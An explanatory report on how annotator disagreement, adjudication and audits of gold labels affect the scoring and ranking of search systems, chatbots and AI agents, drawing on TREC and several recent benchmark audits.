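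The classic evidence on rankings comes from evaluations of search engines. Since the 1990s, research groups have entered their systems in TREC, a series of workshops organised by the US standards agency NIST, where assessors decide which documents are relevant to each topic. Assessors often disagree, and Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested whether this affected the comparison of systems. According to slides from NIST, three people independently judged documents for each of 48 topics. Voorhees combined their judgements in different ways to produce many possible sets of gold labels, and ranked the systems with each set.

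The rankings were very similar. NIST's *Consistency*, another slide on this work, gives an average Kendall's tau of 0.938, so about 3% of system pairs changed order. It reports similar results for other performance measures and for individual versus group judgements.

*Building a Question Answering Test Collection* (Voorhees and Tice, 2000), a companion study, came closer to comparing voting with adjudication. It examined question-answering systems, and its assessors had legitimate differences over whether a response answered the question. NIST's *Judgment Sets (“Qrels”)* lists the label sets used for such a test. One was adjudicated, one followed a strict majority, one accepted an answer if any judge did, and one required all the judges to accept it. Another 100,003 sets were made by picking a single judge's labels for each question. Voorhees and Tice concluded that the comparison of systems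 was stable despite the assessors' differences.

Those systems are now more than 25 years old, and newer ones may be more sensitive to the labels. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a popular 2019 test of neural search systems. Two new annotators per query judged relevance using four grades. They agreed less than annotators in the older study, partly because the queries came without a description of what the user wanted. The overall ranking was still stable, with a tau of 0.897.

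Some systems nevertheless fell sharply. Proprietary language models, and systems trained to imitate them, often ranked lower with the new labels. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development on the same test have fitted systems to the original assessors' opinions. They also estimated a practical ceiling of about 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1, by scoring the human annotators as if they were search systems. The best systems already reach 0.78 to 0.80, so the test can no longer distinguish them from people or reliably rank them against one another.

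When two sets of labels rank a few systems in the same order, that is only limited evidence that the labels themselves agree. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared crowd workers' labels with experts' labels on 2,885 pairs of chatbot answers, using only pairs on which each group was unanimous. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of the pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%, yet both sets of labels ranked the six models in the same order.

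Changing the group of annotators typically shifted the gap between two models by 2.6 percentage points (one standard deviation). The closest two models were 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places, but they didn't. Jha then calculated how the same shifts would affect leaderboards with more models over the same range of scores.

| Models on the leaderboard | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one model changes place |
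|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 99.97% |

This calculation assumes that the shifts are independent and follow a bell curve, and Jha had only six models to check it against. The calculation is compatible with the high correlations from search engines. With 20 models, the same assumptions imply that about 13 of the 190 pairs would swap order, for a tau of about 0.86. Most of the ranking would stay the same, but the top two models could easily trade places.

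Jha compared two groups of people, neither of which adjudicated anything. STABLEVAL's test of ranking stability changed only which annotators voted. For agents, *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* comes closest to showing what adjudication changes, although Im used the human labels to compare scoring methods, not agents. On task correctness, the methods' estimated agreement with the adjudicated labels ranged from 58.4% for an LLM judge to 81.8% for the benchmark's own scoring. On policy compliance, it ranged only from 59.5% to 67.2%, and always answering "compliant" would have reached 68.8%. The narrow gaps between methods help explain why their order on policy compliance changed when Im used only the independently agreed labels.

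*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) includes a category for agent comparisons in which one configuration scores higher under expert labels and the other scores higher under weaker labels. In simulations with known answers, its procedure usually identified these cases, but simulations can't show how common they are on real leaderboards.

No published study appears to have scored the same agents on the same items with both majority-vote and adjudicated labels. A dataset builder who has kept three raw labels per item could do this without running the agents again. Adjudicators would review the disputed items and a random sample of the unanimous ones, without seeing the agents' answers. The builder would then score every agent with both sets of labels and report the change in each score and how many pairs of agents changed order.

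## Errors that survive adjudication and how to find them

Adjudication normally starts with a disagreement, so it can't correct an error when every annotator made the same one. It can also add errors, because an adjudicator may defer to a colleague, follow a personal habit or change a rule halfway through. None of these problems are visible in the finished gold labels. The table below gives a hypothetical example of each, based on the lease item, and a way to check for it.

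| Problem | How it could affect the lease item | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree on a wrong answer | Both annotators stop at the lease and answer 60, so nobody reviews the item | Audit a random sample of agreed items |
| The adjudicator defers to somebody | A senior lawyer comments "clearly 60", and the adjudicator doesn't open the amendment | Have the adjudicator decide before seeing names or comments |
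| One adjudicator's habits become the standard | The adjudicator ignores any amendment without a witness, although the guideline has no such rule | Have a second adjudicator decide a sample |
| A rule changes partway through | The adjudicator starts accepting amendments made by email, but earlier items keep their old labels | Relabel every item the rule covers and release a new version |

### Auditing items that nobody disputed

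In the earlier estimate for 500 items, two annotators agreed on 375. Suppose an auditor samples 100 of these at random, answers each question from the source material and only then looks at the gold label. If four of the gold labels are wrong, the best estimate is that 4% of the agreed labels are wrong, or 15 of the 375. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 9.8%, or from 6 to 37 labels. Even an audit that finds no errors is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%.

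At ten minutes an item, this audit takes about 17 hours, compared with about 121 for labelling the dataset and adjudicating the disputes. The auditor has to search the whole folder, because somebody who starts from the gold label of 60 and its link to clause 9 will find clause 9 and approve the label. Builders can also audit items that look suspicious, but they should count those separately because including them would inflate the estimated error rate.

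More rounds of ordinary review may not find the remaining errors. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that its creators and nine subject experts had already reviewed several times. They used language models to compare each task's instructions with its reference solution, scoring script and software environment, and found 12 defects, all of which the creators confirmed. In one task, the instructions named one data file and the reference solution opened another. Each file name looks reasonable on its own, so a reviewer has to compare the two to notice the problem.

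### Deference, habits and late rules

People defer most easily when they know less than the person they are checking. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) ran a pilot in which annotators checked claims in long research reports written by AI agents. Second annotators whose specialty differed even slightly from the topic often deferred to the main annotator, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate.

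Having the adjudicator record a first answer before reading the comments reduces this risk and makes it possible to measure. Suppose an adjudicator changes 20 answers after reading the comments, and 17 of them change to the most senior annotator's answer. The senior annotator may have found better evidence. To check, another person can decide those 20 items with the evidence links but without the names and comments.

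An audit can stop being independent. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta evaluates agents that answer customers on behalf of businesses. Auditors regularly checked labels from human reviewers. After several months, the auditors' and reviewers' labels no longer disagreed on any measure. Luo and Gao treat the reviewers' accuracy from then on as unmeasurable rather than perfect. The figures would look the same if auditors had started approving whatever label they saw.

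A second adjudicator can reveal the first one's habits. Suppose a second person independently decides 40 of the 125 disputes and disagrees with the first on eight. About 25 of the 125 decisions, or 5% of all 500 gold labels, would then depend on who adjudicated. The share can be higher for judgements that draw on outside knowledge, as it was among the medical adjudicators. The comparison doesn't show who is right, but the builder can look for a pattern in the eight items and write a rule for it. Adjudicators from the same team may share a habit, so the second should come from outside the team if possible.

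When a rule changes late, the builder has to find the earlier items it covers. One easy check is to search for identical inputs with different labels. Xiao and Cai (2026) did this in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* for PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark for judging whether an agent's recorded actions violated a policy. In its stricter test set of 11,545 records, they found 60 groups of identical inputs with conflicting labels, covering 143 records. A system that always gives the same answer to the same input must disagree with at least 61 of those labels.

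Xiao and Cai suggest that these conflicts may come from using summaries of longer runs as inputs, rather than from a late rule. Two different runs may look identical because the summaries left out the detail that distinguished them, so a builder has to reopen the original runs before changing any labels.

### When an agent disagrees with the adjudicated answer

Answers from the systems under test can also help identify suspect labels. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, the researchers' AI agent matched the adjudicated gold answers 79.6% of the time, averaged over ten runs. For one run that scored 77.8%, the senior haematologist examined all 115 answers, out of 469, that differed from the gold answers.

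| What the haematologist concluded | Answers | Share of the 115 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent made a clinically significant error | 33 | 28.7% |
| The agent made a minor error | 24 | 20.9% |
| The agent was partly correct | 6 | 5.2% |
| The agent's answer was acceptable, or the record was ambiguous | 39 | 33.9% |
| The gold answer was wrong and the agent was right | 11 | 9.6% |
| The software failed | 2 | 1.7% |

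Only 57 of the 115 differences were plain errors by the agent. At least 11 of the 469 gold answers (2.3%) were wrong, even though two oncologists had answered each question and a haematologist had settled their disagreements. Most of the ambiguous cases had also gone unnoticed. The haematologist had classed only ten disputes as ambiguous during adjudication, so at least 29 of the 39 ambiguous answers concerned questions not classed that way, though the two categories are defined slightly differently.

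Correcting the 11 gold answers would raise the agent's score by at most 11/469, or 2.3 percentage points. Also giving full credit for the other 39 would raise it by at most 50/469 in total, or 10.7 percentage points.

These are upper limits because some of the 115 answers had already earned partial credit. The 354 answers that matched completely account for 75.5 points of the score, so the other 2.3 points must be partial credit, equivalent to about 11 full answers. If all of that credit had gone to the 50 answers in question, giving them full credit would add the equivalent of only about 39 full answers, or 8.3 points.

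| How to treat the 50 answers | Agent's score on this run |
|---|---|
| Keep the adjudicated gold answers | 77.8% |
| Correct the 11 wrong gold answers | At most 80.1% |
| Also accept the 39 defensible answers | 86.1% to 88.5% |

The first change corrects mistakes, while accepting the 39 defensible answers changes what counts as correct on the benchmark. Neither result is directly comparable to the 79.6% average, which comes from ten runs.

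The review also excluded the 354 matching answers, so if the agent and the gold answer contained the same error, the agent kept its credit. This kind of review can only raise the agent's score. Nobody reviewed where the best comparison system, which scored 75.8%, differed from the gold answers, so rescoring both systems with the 11 corrections would favour the agent.

The haematologist had also adjudicated the original disputes, which makes the 11 admitted errors more convincing, but the haematologist may have repeated other errors. An oncologist classified 46 of the 115 differences without seeing the haematologist's categories, and agreement between the two had a kappa of 0.667. The oncologist was one of the four original annotators, so neither reviewer was new to the dataset.

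### When most models disagree with the gold label

In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of replacing a gold label with the models' answer when many models reject the label. They ran ten models on 48,662 cybersecurity questions and flagged 1,140 on which at least half of the models with usable answers chose the same non-gold answer. GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of these against authoritative sources, such as official vulnerability records and internet standards.

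| Result of the check | Questions | Effect of adopting the models' answer |
|---|---|---|
| The gold label was wrong and the models were right | 238 (23.8%) | Corrects an error |
| The gold label was right | 653 (65.4%) | Creates an error |
| Both were wrong | 16 (1.6%) | Replaces one error with another |
| The sources didn't settle it | 91 (9.1%) | Unknown |

Adopting the models' answers would have increased the number of wrong labels from 254 to 669 on the 907 questions that GPT-5.4 could settle. Models often make the same mistake, as Kohli's panel of LLM judges did, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks.

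A flag is still a useful reason to check a question, since reviewers would find about one wrong gold label for every four flagged questions they checked. One flagged question asked for the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data. The gold answer was 60 bytes, but most models correctly answered 52.

These percentages depend heavily on decisions by GPT-5.4, which was also one of the ten models tested and may have favoured its own answers. Two people checked 50 of its decisions and confirmed 46. Of the other four, two were wrong and two could not be settled from the cited evidence. The 23.8% applies only to questions that the models had flagged, so it can't be used as an error rate for the benchmarks or to estimate how many wrong labels the models had accepted.

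### Auditing disputes before scoring

Huang and colleagues turn the right to challenge a label into a regular procedure called Audit-then-Score. Their benchmark tests systems that check claims in AI-written research reports. Each claim has a label and a written rationale, both of which can change:

1. A new system labels every claim in the current version and gives its reasons.
2. Wherever its label differs from the benchmark's, it submits its proposed label with evidence.
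3. An auditor compares this evidence with the existing rationale and accepts the proposal only if it is stronger.
4. The accepted changes become a new version of the benchmark.
5. The new version is used to score the system.

To measure whether this improves the labels, Huang and colleagues hid claims with known answers among the others. They made most of these by planting an error in a real claim. In one, they changed "about one antibiotic-resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells" to one per 300. PhD students who had published in the relevant field first labelled the claims alone, then audited proposals from three increasingly capable agents.

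| Round | Agent the experts audited | Accuracy on known answers | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The three audits together took about half as much expert time as the original labelling. Huang and colleagues also calculated that final accuracy would have been 89.5% if the experts had audited a random three-quarters of the disputes, and 76.2% if they had audited a random quarter.

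The experts' initial 60.8% accuracy was measured on 143 claims with known answers, 120 of which were planted errors, so it doesn't show how often they mislabel ordinary claims. Marking every claim as unsupported would have scored 84%, and experts who only became more suspicious would also have improved their score. A builder using hidden answers should therefore report accuracy separately for true and false claims. The experts also reviewed the same claims in each round, and no comparison group reviewed them again without an agent's help.

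The results still show why evidence matters. Huang and colleagues report how often experts changed their minds on claims with known answers, and the totals match those of the first audit. When the agent was right and the expert was wrong, the expert switched to the right answer on 32 of 40 claims. When the agent was wrong and the expert was right, the expert gave up the right answer on 4 of 23. Both were wrong on another 16 claims, and all 16 stayed wrong. A system can't dispute a label it agrees with, so Audit-then-Score, like ordinary adjudication, misses errors that both sides share.

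### Drift towards the challengers

A benchmark revised through challenges can come to favour the systems that challenge its labels, just as Cecil and Freedman's reference labels favoured the LLM judge whose flags had helped to build them. Huang and colleagues' DeepFact-Eval was the challenger in the last two rounds and then scored 83.4% on the resulting benchmark, compared with 69.1% for the best competing system with the same underlying model.

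That competitor, GPT-Researcher, never had a chance to dispute a label. Huang and colleagues held no further audit because no competitor beat DeepFact-Eval on the hidden claims. Challengers couldn't change the known answers to those claims, so their failure to beat it is good evidence that DeepFact-Eval was better. The size of its lead is less certain. SmolAgents had challenged the labels in the first audit and still scored only 68.8%, so taking part in an audit didn't guarantee a high score.

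Huang and colleagues plan to use AI agents as auditors for most future updates. As safeguards, they keep testing the labels against the hidden answers and will ask experts to re-audit the benchmark once updates have changed more than 5% of its labels. That threshold is fairly loose, because changing 5% of the labels can move the gap between two systems by up to ten points. Tests against the hidden answers may also miss drift in the labels, because planted errors have clear answers and drift is more likely on claims that informed people could dispute.

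Builders can reduce the risk by letting every system in a comparison submit disputes, and by hiding from the auditor which rationale is the existing one. Huang and colleagues used a blind comparison to examine SciFact, an older dataset of scientific claims. Verdicts from the agent DeepFact-Eval differed from 29 of SciFact's 188 labels. In 12 of these cases, the dataset's own evidence didn't support its label. For the other 17, experts compared the two rationales without knowing which came from the dataset. They preferred the agent's in four cases and the dataset's in six, and couldn't decide in seven.

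From this, Huang and colleagues estimated that the agent's accuracy was 94.7% instead of 84.6%. They counted the agent as correct in all 12 cases with unsupported labels, and assumed the seven undecided cases would split the way the decided ones did, with four for the agent and six for the label. But a label can lack support without the opposite label being right. The agent's accuracy would be 86.7% if only the four cases decided for it were counted as correct, and 96.8% if every case except the six decided against it were.

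### Wrong verdicts in agent benchmarks

Two groups of researchers re-examined recorded agent runs to check whether the benchmarks had scored them correctly. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, studied agents that operate websites and desktop software. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, studied agents that call tools such as databases and web services.

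| | Computer-use audit | Tool-calling audit |
|---|---|---|
| Runs reviewed | 150, all recorded as failures | 496, both passes and failures |
| Reviewers | Two language models on every run, two human groups on 104 | Three experts |
| Wrong verdicts | 23 (15.3%) | 92 (18.5%) |
| Lowest rate | 0%, WorkArena (24 runs) | 9.8%, tau2-bench (112 runs) |
| Highest rate | 21.7%, WebArena and AssistantBench (23 runs each) | 30.5%, LiveMCPBench (95 runs) |

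In the computer-use audit, 16 of the 23 wrong verdicts came from scoring programs that rejected a valid result. The other seven came from tasks that no agent could complete. One of those tasks was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

The human groups reviewed all 74 runs on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed. Only the two models labeled the other 46 runs. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, one human group judged 20.2% of the verdicts wrong and the other 13.5%. The models' figures were 13.5% and 7.7%. Dong and colleagues settled differences between the human groups by majority vote, so the audit didn't fully adjudicate its disputes. The published confidence interval, 10.4% to 22.0%, covers uncertainty from the choice of runs but not from the choice of reviewers.

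Reviewers also caught fewer scoring errors without screenshots. One model found eight valid results that a scoring program had rejected, compared with 14 when it had screenshots. The other found six, compared with ten. An audit based only on text logs would therefore have made the benchmarks look more reliable.

Dong and colleagues didn't review any passes, so their study can't show whether correcting the verdicts would raise or lower an agent's score overall. The tool-calling audit shows why both passes and failures need review. On tau2-bench, the experts found eight runs wrongly marked as failures and three wrongly marked as passes. The verdict error rate was 11/112, or 9.8%, but correcting the verdicts would raise the agent's score by only (8 − 3)/112, or 4.5 points.

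One of the wrongly failed runs was scored against a wrong gold answer. A customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. Two reservations remained, at $402 and $306, so the agent answered $708. The scoring program required the answer to contain "1628", a total that included the reservations the customer was cancelling. In a run that wrongly passed, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a person without processing the returns. The benchmark passed the run because it expected the database to be unchanged, and it was.

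The three experts spent 89 hours in total, or about 11 minutes per run, and adjudicated their disagreements. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe the review without reporting how often the experts disagreed. They introduce a competing benchmark in the same paper, which gave them an interest in finding faults in existing ones. The worked examples are more persuasive than the overall rate because readers can check the arithmetic.

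### Sending a dispute to the right repair

When an agent and a benchmark disagree, correcting the gold label may not fix the cause of the disagreement. In Luo and Gao's system, a human reviewer and an LLM judge label each sampled conversation separately. If their labels differ, a more experienced reviewer decides between them. The dispute leads to a corrected label, a revised guideline or an improved judge, depending on the cause.

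| Dispute | What was wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The expected total includes cancelled flights | The label | Correct the total and check other items calculated the same way |
| Annotators disagree on whether repairing a violation counts as compliance | The specification | Write a rule and relabel every run it covers |
| The scoring program rejects a correct list because of its wording | The judge | Fix the program and test it on answers known to be right and wrong |

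Luo and Gao also show why the judge needs a separate audit. Their judge had been in use for more than a year when they first compared it with independently audited labels. They scored it by taking the share of defective conversations it caught and subtracting the share of sound ones it wrongly flagged. A perfect judge would score 1, and random guessing would score 0. On failures caused by the agent's own abilities, the judge scored −0.022. Its score rose to 0.550 after repeated changes to the guidelines, the judge and the reviewers' training. These changes overlapped, so the study can't show which helped most.

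Xiao and Cai separate corrections that only require rescoring old results from those that require new runs. In RuleArena Tax, one line of a tax form tells the taxpayer to enter zero if a subtraction gives a negative number. The program that calculated the gold answers left out this step. Correcting the program changed 27 of 300 gold answers, and Xiao and Cai could rescore the models' saved answers because the task hadn't changed.

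| Model | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT6 Luna | 241 | 261 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 209 | 224 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 195 | 220 |

The order stayed the same, but the gap between Haiku and Gemma shrank from 14 answers to four. A tax question in another benchmark came with an excerpt of the law that omitted the tax rates. Adding the rates would give the models new information, so their old answers can't be scored on the repaired question. The same applies when a builder adds a missing document to an agent's folder or rewrites a policy the agent must follow.

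### What a dataset should publish

Readers can check an adjudicated dataset only if the builder releases more than the gold labels. The table below gives one use for each part of the record.

| What to publish | What others can do with it |
|---|---|
| Raw labels with annotator codes and evidence links | Recalculate agreement and see what a vote would have chosen |
| The number of adjudicated items, the decisions and the reasons | Check individual decisions and look for habits |
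| Results of audits, including the audit of agreed items | Estimate how many errors remain |
| Excluded items and the reason for each | See whether the builder removed difficult questions |
| Version numbers and a list of changes, including who or what prompted each one | Compare systems on the same labels and look for drift |
| Scores under other defensible labels | See which conclusions depend on disputed items |

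Evaluations should report the number of items before and after exclusions, including exclusions made by the scoring program. Xiao and Cai found that ConditionalQA's official scoring program ignored questions for which a system submitted no answer. Gemma submitted answers to 232 of 285 questions and scored 58.0%. Counting the missing answers as wrong lowered its score to 47.2%.

Some dataset builders keep test answers private so that developers can't train systems on them, and personal files may be too sensitive to release. Builders can still publish the counts, audit results and alternative scores, and let outside researchers inspect the labels under an agreement.

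To compute alternative scores, the builder first marks the items that have more than one defensible answer. Suppose 40 of 500 items do. On the other 460, agent A is right 391 times and agent B 396 times. On the 40 marked items, A gives the gold answer 30 times and another defensible answer four times. B gives the gold answer 20 times and another defensible answer 17 times.

| Treatment of the 40 disputed items | Agent A | Agent B |
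|---|---|---|
| Accept only the gold answer | 84.2% | 83.2% |
| Accept any defensible answer | 85.0% | 86.6% |
| Exclude them | 85.0% | 86.1% |

Agent A leads only when the adjudicator's choice on those 40 items counts as the only correct answer. A builder who published just the first row would rank the agents partly by how often their answers matched the adjudicator's preferences.
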